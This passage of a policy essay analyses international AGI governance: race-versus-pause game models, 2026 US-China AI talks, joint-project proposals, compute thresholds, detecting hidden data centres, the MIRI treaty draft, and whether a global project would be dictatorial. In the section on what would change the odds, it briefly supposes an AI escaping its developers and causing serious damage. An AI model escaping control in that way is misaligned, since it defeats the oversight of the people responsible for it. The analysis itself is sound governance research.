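In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and 1 minus the "winner's advantage" if its rival wins safely. The winner's advantage is 0 if losing does no harm and 1 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a cost, C. This cost can be greater than 1, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, where a disaster was no worse than victory by the most hated rival.

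Based on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues give a state that races and wins a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is slower. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races and the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time under the paper's main assumptions.

Suppose the winner takes everything, and that victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and losing control −C. If its rival pauses, a government can expect 0.5 from pausing too and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, because it will probably win but may lose control. Racing stops being worthwhile when C reaches about 1.6, so each government has to believe that losing control would be worse than a safe defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory.

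If your rival races, the danger exists whether or not you pause, and the main effect of pausing is to give your rival the prize. You would then pause only if C were at least 8.9. The table gives both figures for some other cases, using the paper's formulas.

| Situation | C needed for a mutual pause to hold | C needed to pause while the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
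| The same, but with twice the uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first case, but with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state ahead, with a 73% chance of winning a fair contest | 2.8 | 4.3 for the leader, 13.4 for the follower |

When C is between the two figures for equal rivals, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and it is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. The more frightened the governments are, the less trust they need. If C is 2, the formulas imply that a government should pause only if it puts the chance of its rival pausing at 79% or more. If C is 4, a 31% chance is enough. Frightened governments could therefore pause even with fairly poor inspections, while mildly worried ones would need very good inspections.

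A mutual pause is harder to sustain when one side is ahead, because the follower expects to lose a fair contest and is tempted to cheat. If the lead is large enough, the leader may pause whatever the follower does, while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A promise to share the benefits would help by reducing the winner's advantage. In the last row of the table, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost needed from 2.8 to less than 1.7.

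The results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5% chance of losing control instead of 15%, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. In this model, a government that thinks its engineers will keep control has no reason to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by scientists, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. This is decent evidence about scientists and the public, but much weaker evidence about the people who would have to sign a treaty. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the model requires both governments to be afraid at the same time.

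### From stopping to building together

In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of being that state, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. A joint project that divided the benefits equally would give each state the same 0.5 without the risk of losing, so the argument for a joint pause also partly supports a joint project.

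Agreement is harder when one state is ahead. A leader with a 73% chance of winning a fair contest would want about 73% of the benefits, and would see an equal split as a loss. A follower might accept a smaller share. But if the leader also got enough votes to control the finished AI, joining the project would amount to losing the race for the follower.

Cheating is also more tempting in a joint project than during a moratorium, because a departing member could take the model weights with it. If leaving guaranteed victory, the cost needed to keep two equal partners together would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. A partner that thought the other was about to leave would not stay, however high the cost.

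The model also leaves out that a joint project, unlike an agreement to stop, would require two governments to decide where the laboratory should be, who should run it, what the AI should value and who may use it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. The first session was part of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

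After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their official texts are almost identical. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) schedules the next exchange for November. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), has "by November" and replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for all AI. None of the eight items in China's text limits AI development or sets up joint research.

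Nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), the exchange was still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

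It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, in a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The next day Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

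In these talks, the two governments are trying to avoid an accident while still competing. Neither has offered to share a laboratory, pool its chips or slow down, so the talks are not even the beginning of a joint project.

Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

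Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then promised to oppose regulation that would stifle it, though reports differ on how he described that regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, gives the word as "robust", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives it as "globalist". If he said "globalist", he might still accept a deal between the United States and China. Either way, it is hard to imagine an international body with power over American laboratories while he is president.

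Xi sounds more cooperative. He has called for shared rules and technical standards, and for China and the United States to work together to keep AI under human control. Shared rules would be a smaller sacrifice for China, the weaker competitor, because they would also restrain the United States. But Xi has not offered to give up Chinese AGI, and *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that both presidents have rejected calls from American technology leaders to slow down.

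Even modest talks between the U.S. and China are useful, and people who study them mostly recommend keeping them modest. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on an older agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. A joint AGI project would meet almost none of these conditions.

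The two governments are also short of people to carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the endorsement of two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. The governments cannot yet say which officials would handle contact between them, so they are far from being able to run a laboratory together.

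### What the companies would lose

The effect on a company would depend on whether it won the contract to build AGI. Under Forethought's plan, the winner would get larger training runs than it could otherwise afford, but the project would own the resulting models and intellectual property, and would decide when to release them. The losers could no longer train the largest models freely. Those worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares in the project, which would partly compensate them for the lost business.

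AI companies' shareholders would probably fight a global project or demand compensation, which would cost more as the companies became more valuable. The companies' strongest source of bargaining power may be their staff, because a government can take over a data centre much more easily than it can make researchers work well.

Some company leaders are nevertheless sympathetic. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, spoke in January 2026 in favour of a final phase of AGI development that would resemble CERN. Companies could compete while competition was reasonably safe and cooperate once it became dangerous. But there may be no way to tell when the final phase has begun. The leading company would also have the most to lose by stopping then, and its executives give up nothing by supporting the idea before that point.

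Companies might try to slow down together without waiting for governments, and Dario Amodei's call for slower development suggests that some would like to. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. Having a good motive may not protect them. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

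Supporters of a joint slowdown can reply that sharing safety research is very different from fixing output, and that the law lets competitors lobby together for a rule that binds them all. Critics can answer that three or four very rich companies would also profit from an agreement that kept newcomers out, whatever they said about safety. Both arguments have merit, and Congress could settle the matter by exempting a supervised slowdown or a joint project from antitrust law. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a reason to want the government involved.

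### A joint laboratory or inspections

Some critics call a joint laboratory a distraction from inspection. A laboratory would not stop anyone from building AGI elsewhere, so governments would need to inspect one another's data centres anyway. Inspections could also begin while the two countries still distrusted each other. Negotiators have limited time, and they could spend years arguing over a laboratory's votes and contracts before making anyone safer.

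Advocates of a joint laboratory, such as Goldstein and Salib, reply that it is hard to persuade countries to accept an agreement that only restricts them. A laboratory would give them something in exchange. It would also keep the two countries at the same level, whereas with inspections alone, one might pull ahead without breaking the agreement. Inspectors who do no research of their own may miss new methods, as the American planners of 1946 feared.

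The critics seem to be right that working inspections should come before a joint laboratory. Once inspections work, governments can slow down without a joint laboratory and decide later whether they want one. Without working inspections, it adds one more competitor to the race. But the worry from 1946 is a good argument for a small joint institute that studies how to test and monitor AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues for practical cooperation on safety alongside competition, which such an institute would fit much better than a shared AGI project would.

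### A convention in an emergency

MacAskill has another proposal that requires much less of governments now. When AI reached certain capability thresholds, development would pause for one month and an international convention would meet to decide how to govern what came next. The thresholds would presumably mark the approach of an intelligence explosion.

A promise to meet if an intelligence explosion begins is attractive because sceptics and believers could both agree to it. A president who thinks this will never happen would not expect to have to keep the promise. If it did happen, leaders would meet when they had the most reason to be afraid and before the leading country had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

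However, someone would have to judge publicly whether AI had reached a threshold, and this would be hard. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup varied so widely that, if the threshold had been a doubling, whether AI had reached it would have depended on which estimate governments believed. The leading company would have a reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

A month is also very short, since even the interim Intelsat agreement took two years. A convention could succeed in a month only if diplomats had already settled most of their differences and arrived with a nearly finished treaty.

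If the leading American AI company paused for a month and its Chinese rivals did not, it would lose about a third of its present lead. A treaty would be worth that loss, but a president might not accept it without some assurance that China would pause too. If the month ended without an agreement, the race would resume with a smaller American lead and everyone more alarmed.

### What would change the odds

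A frightening event is the most obvious thing that could make governments cooperate, but the effect would depend on what frightened them. If an AI escaped from its developers and caused serious damage, both governments would have more reason to fear losing control, which makes a mutual pause easier to sustain in Roussel and colleagues' model. A pause becomes harder to sustain if they have more reason to fear losing the race, as they would if AI gave one army an easy victory. Even an event that might have made governments fear losing control can make them fear losing the race instead. Bessent, for example, responded to Chinese models used in cyberattacks by insisting on an American lead.

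Better inspections would raise the odds of any agreement, especially if leaders are only moderately afraid. A believable offer to share the benefits with whichever country was behind would also raise them. A growing American lead would probably lower them, because the United States would need partners less and China would have more reason to cheat on a pause. If China learned to make advanced chips itself, the allies' control of the supply chain would no longer keep it out of the race, and there would be much less reason for a project without China.

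Domestic politics could matter as much as strategy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an AGI project would need to continue after both leaders have left office. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and senators from both parties would have to defend giving China a share of the most valuable technology in the world.

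A global AGI project looks very unlikely now. An American-led coalition would face fewer obstacles, but the US government shows little sign of wanting to share control even with its allies. A narrow agreement between the United States and China on testing or on military uses of AI is much more plausible. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Agreeing to let each other's experts test an advanced model would be a bigger step towards a joint project than anything the two countries have agreed so far.

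## Whether rival projects could be detected and stopped

A joint project would end the race only if nobody else could build AGI. Its members would have to detect a rival months before it finished, and be able to stop it. Most plans focus on hardware, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A finished model is much easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

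### How a compute threshold works

Forethought's draft treaty sets its compute threshold, the limit on the calculations used to train one model, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Researchers usually measure hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations per second under favourable conditions. One H100 would take about 32,000 years to reach the limit, a data centre with 10,000 would take a little over three years, and one with 100,000 would take about four months.

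Inspectors can apply this limit without understanding the model. The developer declares a training run in advance, and the inspectors multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the total is above the limit, the developer needs permission. After the run, the inspectors check that the developer used the chips as declared.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with computation limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Even Forethought's limit, at the top of that range, may soon affect ordinary frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the computation used to train leading models has been growing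 about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 17 months.

### Why the limit has to fall

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, an ability that once took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Forethought's draft would let the project adjust the threshold to account for this.

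Threefold a year is probably too low an estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to Forethought's limit.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What matches 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after three years | H100s needed to do it in four months |
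|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 12,500 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 100 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Fewer than one |

The last row is hard to believe, and Ho calls the evidence shoddy. But there is an even higher estimate for developers catching up with what others have already built. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the computation needed to reach a known level of ability halves every two months. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and Barnett works there too.

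A secret project with only a few hundred chips might not benefit from the full rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that work better the more computation a developer uses. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in tiny experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times larger. However, Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress, and some of the best data comes from stronger models. A secret project could cheaply train on the answers of a model that anyone can use.

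### Finding chips and data centres

New chips are the easiest to watch. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all these chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. Inspectors at these companies could follow every chip from the factory to an approved data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain feasible for years, because nobody could secretly build a factory for such chips today.

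Inspectors could also monitor declared data centres by installing cameras, measuring electricity use and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to check the results. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while allowing finished models to run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a cluster even if the two sides trust none of the same processors. If all these methods failed, inspectors could switch the chips off and check that they stayed off.

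Verification is likely to fail first at hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. One with 1,000 H100s may have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In the public test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the owners of a secret site would also try to hide it, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would then go undetected.

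There are certainly enough untraced chips for a rival project. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would fill ten data centres, each large enough to reach Forethought's limit in four months.

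If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a job to a third each year, a job that needs 100,000 chips now would need 10,000 in about two years, or in one year if they cut it to a tenth. A rival could then work in buildings that satellites might miss. Governments that relied on finding data centres would therefore have only a year or two before the method became unreliable, unless they also slowed the improvement of algorithms.

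Two other gaps could shorten that period. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, which are an obvious place for a secret project. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled adversary might evade these measures.

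### Chips already sold and models already released

Controls on new chips don't cover the chips that people already have. A hidden stockpile becomes more useful every year even if its owner never adds to it, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The chips typically last only a few years, but that may be long enough for a rival to build AGI.

Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, though they can ban new releases and try to limit how much anyone retrains the old ones. Barnett therefore considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Such models include those that could substantially speed up AI research, since they might produce something worse.

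Barnett proposes never training such a model, because once it exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A joint AGI project would aim to train one, which makes it harder to protect in this respect than a ban. Monitoring large training runs would no longer be enough to keep AGI exclusive to the project, because a frontier model may need 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would also have to check whether even small clusters were running stolen weights.

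### Watching research

If better algorithms make the limit ineffective, governments could restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are complying. Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview scientists, place permanent auditors in AI companies and have AI systems read the companies' code. Sting operations could catch researchers willing to join a secret project. The list also includes polygraphs, although Scher acknowledges that scientists have not found them reliable for screening.

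Research is hard to police because it can take so little equipment. Around half of the innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more chips. It also needs people with rare skills. Scher thinks the people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to notice if many of the best disappeared into a secret programme.

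Most people would obey the law even without close monitoring. Scher guesses informally that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This sounds plausible for companies, which could not easily raise money for an illegal project, but we can infer little from it about a government that has decided to cheat.

AI systems that do research would weaken these methods, because such systems are easy to copy and do not show up in interviews or employment records. One advantage, according to Scher, is that people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI than of scientists. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up research, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models. A government founding a joint project in December 2026 would have to assume that outsiders already had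 some of this help.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine these controls in a draft treaty written at MIRI. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing AI. The main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, without a special exemption.
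- Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques.
- Nobody may retrain an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the treaty harder to verify, is restricted or illegal.

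The cluster rule makes secret training slow, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It protects less well against retraining, because 16 unmonitored chips running at the same speed could reach the retraining limit in 73 days.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. But as drafted, either of the two countries could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites.

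Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never signed the agreement. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

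MIRI's penalties are far harsher than the loss of AI-related trade under Forethought's plan. Losing that trade would be unlikely to deter a government that expected to have AGI within months. MIRI's penalties might deter a small country, but a threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China is hard to believe, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. Those two countries would comply mainly because each wanted the agreement to survive, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither is worried enough to sign it now.

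### A joint project as a way out of the ban

In most proposals for a joint project, governments set it up to replace the race. In the MIRI plan, a joint project might come much later, as one of the conditions for lifting the ban. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what its designers intend. By then inspectors would have had time to improve their methods, and the American lead might matter less, so the two countries could find it easier to agree on equal terms.

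In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how bans on frontier AI should end and finds that no comparable treaty on weapons or the environment states what success would look like. A ban could end when a global project is created, which would be easy to verify and would let governments decide together how much to spend on safety. But creating the project would not show that building AGI had become safe, and the project would still have to work out when to proceed.

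Finke's more serious concern is that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. Governments do not usually try to create something stronger than themselves, so they might never create such a project, and the ban might never end. If the treaty also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing. The problem applies equally to a project founded without a ban. If it became more powerful than its members, the sanctions and threats that worked on outsiders would no longer work on the project.

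Finke would instead end the agreement after five years. Before then, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties could extend the agreement by two years if they disagreed. They could also leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If the computation needed kept falling tenfold a year, it would fall 100,000-fold over the five years, so the limits would need constant revision unless the research ban worked.

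### How long the project would stay ahead

If China stayed outside an American-led project, the main difficulty would be making it stop, not finding its data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one at a publicly known location in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Under the same favourable assumptions as before, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about five months.

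If a global project could not detect and stop its rivals, its lead would depend on its advantage in computing power. If the computation needed for a given result falls tenfold each year, America's fivefold advantage over China gives it a lead of about eight months, the time it takes for a fifth of the computation to achieve the same result. If it falls threefold each year, the lead is about a year and a half. These estimates are rough because they assume that both sides have equally good algorithms and use similar shares of their chips for training.

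Most measured gaps are closer to the shorter figure, or below it. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests may better indicate what a defector could build.

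The gap in computing power could last for some time. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. By the same reasoning, a ninefold advantage would amount to a lead of one to two years. But the gap depends on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot tell how China uses its computing power without a scheme for identifying customers.

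A project that excluded China would therefore probably have a lead of between a few months and two years, and each month it paused would use up a month of that lead. The lead might be enough for a short pause during an intelligence explosion, but not for the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

A project that included both the United States and China would be better able to stop rivals, as long as neither left. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped advancing AI but let everyone else continue, the next country or company would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two could do a lot to prevent that, since most other countries depend on them for chips or trade. They could also stop their companies from publishing new weights, which are the cheapest way for anyone else to catch up. The main danger would be one of the two leaving with a copy of the project's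 model, since only a shortage of chips would then hold that country back.

### The objection to worldwide enforcement

Keeping the project exclusive requires powers that many people would find alarming in any other context. Officials would inspect private data centres, interview scientists about their work, read companies' code and perhaps monitor researchers' computers. They might punish people for publishing an idea. If the amount of computation needed for dangerous AI kept falling, they would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A government could easily use the same powers against critics or business rivals.

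Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of their plan, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. These precedents show that governments can exercise such powers, but the record of surveillance gives little reason to trust that they will use them well.

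The research ban is partly meant to avoid the need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumers' machines would be wrong, and they want to stop algorithms from improving to the point where someone might think it necessary. They would restrict the work of tens of thousands of researchers to avoid watching everybody. People who care about scientific freedom may still object, but they would have to explain how else to keep the computing limit from falling.

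This defence works better for a ban than for a joint AGI project. Under the ban, nobody would have superintelligence, so the inspectors' powers would at least prevent a greater concentration of power. A joint project would need similar inspectors and would also build the superintelligence. Its advocates could reduce the danger of concentrated power by separating the laboratory from the agency that polices outsiders, as the plan from the Centre for International Governance Innovation does.

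## What would make an AGI project dictatorial

Many people would call an AGI project dictatorial if it could search data centres, punish researchers and decide who may use AGI, even if democracies had founded it. Its supporters might reply that a vote among governments is the opposite of dictatorship. Both groups could be right, because they may mean different things by "dictatorial".

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was a magistrate who took almost complete command in an emergency and, by tradition, gave it up within six months. Today people usually mean a ruler they cannot get rid of. Being unable to contest decisions, refuse them or remove whoever makes them is the core of the charge, but people who call a project dictatorial may have any of these complaints in mind:

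- Only a few people decide.
- The people affected cannot remove the decision-makers.
- They cannot contest the decisions or refuse to go along with them.
- The decision-makers' power covers every subject.
- Nobody can undo the arrangement later.

Concentrated power, unchecked power and permanence often go together, but they don't have to. The Roman dictator was one person with very wide powers, but those powers soon expired. The justices of the US Supreme Court are few and serve for life, but they can rule only on cases that someone brings, and the country can overrule them by amending its constitution. In a referendum, millions of voters can strip a minority of its rights. Many countries are stuck with the railway gauge that engineers chose in the nineteenth century, but the gauge doesn't give anyone power over them.

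### Depending on someone's goodwill

A ruler who treats everyone well may still be a dictator. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) draws on an idea that goes back to Rome to explain that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, even if they never use it. The classic example, which Pettit also gave in an interview with Persuasion, is a slave whose master happens to be kind. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. If an employer could fire you for your political opinions but lets you speak freely at election time, you are speaking with the employer's permission.

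Pettit is most concerned with domination that affects basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A ban on very large training runs would matter little by this standard, because almost nobody could do one anyway. But if a country's hospitals relied on the project's AI, a board that could switch it off at will would have power over nearly everyone in the country.

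Deception counts as interference, so whoever controlled a very persuasive AI could dominate people without using force. The victims might never find out, but on Pettit's account people can lack freedom without knowing it.

Every government interferes with its citizens, if only by taxing them, so Pettit needs a way to tell acceptable interference from domination. Governments can dominate people by refusing to let them leave, by treating similar cases differently, or by making whatever laws they like. The remedies are a right to leave, general laws that independent courts apply, and democratic control. Democratic control includes elections and the freedom to challenge the government in court, in the media and on the streets.

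If these remedies work, people will have good reason to see a decision that goes against them as bad luck. Pettit's example is someone who learns that the government will build a prison near their home. They may hate the idea, but they can accept it if a fair process would have chosen the same place whatever the officials thought of them. A country denied a training licence could reason the same way if published rules had stopped everyone else with a similar model. It would have much less reason to accept the refusal if one rival government had the power to grant the licence on its own.

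A global project would find it hard to provide a right to leave. Pettit thinks that everyone has to live under some state because history has left no alternative, not because any state has the power to make them. In his view, a state forces its citizens to live under it only if it stops them from leaving. But if one project controlled AGI everywhere, open borders would be little help, because people would find the same project wherever they went.

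### Dictators in a vote

Voting theory has an exact definition of a dictator. Each member has a number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. A member is a dictator if:

its own votes ≥ the quota, and everyone else's votes combined < the quota

Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 of every 100 votes. If an ordinary decision needs 51, the United States is a dictator on ordinary decisions, because it can pass them alone and the other members, with 48, can't pass any without it. If a major decision needs 67, the United States isn't a dictator on major decisions, but it has a veto. If 40 votes were enough to order an inspection, nobody would be a dictator on inspections, because either the United States or the other members together could order one.

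This definition is useful because anyone can check whether a draft treaty would create a dictator. But it covers only formal votes on one type of decision. Someone with 52% of the shares in a bakery may be a dictator by this definition and do no harm, and the members of a board without a dictator can still jointly dominate everyone else. Measuring the influence of members who are not dictators takes further calculation.

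Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a case much like a vote among three equal members. A slave has three masters, any two of whom can together overpower him. If one wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two. Simpson argues that he is no freer if all three are kind, because two of them could still change their minds and join forces. He would still have reason to flatter them.

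Simpson uses this case to argue that freedom as Pettit understands it is impossible. Citizens can protect one another from the government only if together they are strong enough to resist it, but then they are also strong enough to crush any one citizen. Pettit replies that citizens can act together only in ways they already have plans for, such as voting or suing the government, because they are not an organisation that can adopt any plan it chooses. None of these ways of acting lets them pick on one person. Pettit concedes that citizens might one day act outside the constitution against a minority, but thinks this matters only to the extent that it is likely.

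The reply seems better suited to millions of voters than to the board of an AGI project. Nine governments with a shared staff could easily meet and form a new plan, including one to abuse their power. Adding members makes such a plan harder to agree on, which is a real protection, but outsiders would still be relying on the members not to agree.

### Who has a right to set the rules

Even a body that is clearly not a dictatorship needs some right to tell people what to do. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane examine where such a right could come from. They define a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule, rather than one that people merely believe has it. They reject some obvious sources of legitimacy.

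The consent of governments is not enough to keep an AGI project from being dictatorial, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and cannot consent on their behalf. Requiring every government to consent would also give tyrants a veto. The consent of democracies is better but still not enough. A weak democracy may join the World Trade Organization because it would lose too much by staying out, and a country might join an AGI project for the same reason if that were the only way to buy advanced chips. International officials also make many decisions that voters never hear about. And democracies have little reason to look after people in other countries, many of whom are much poorer.

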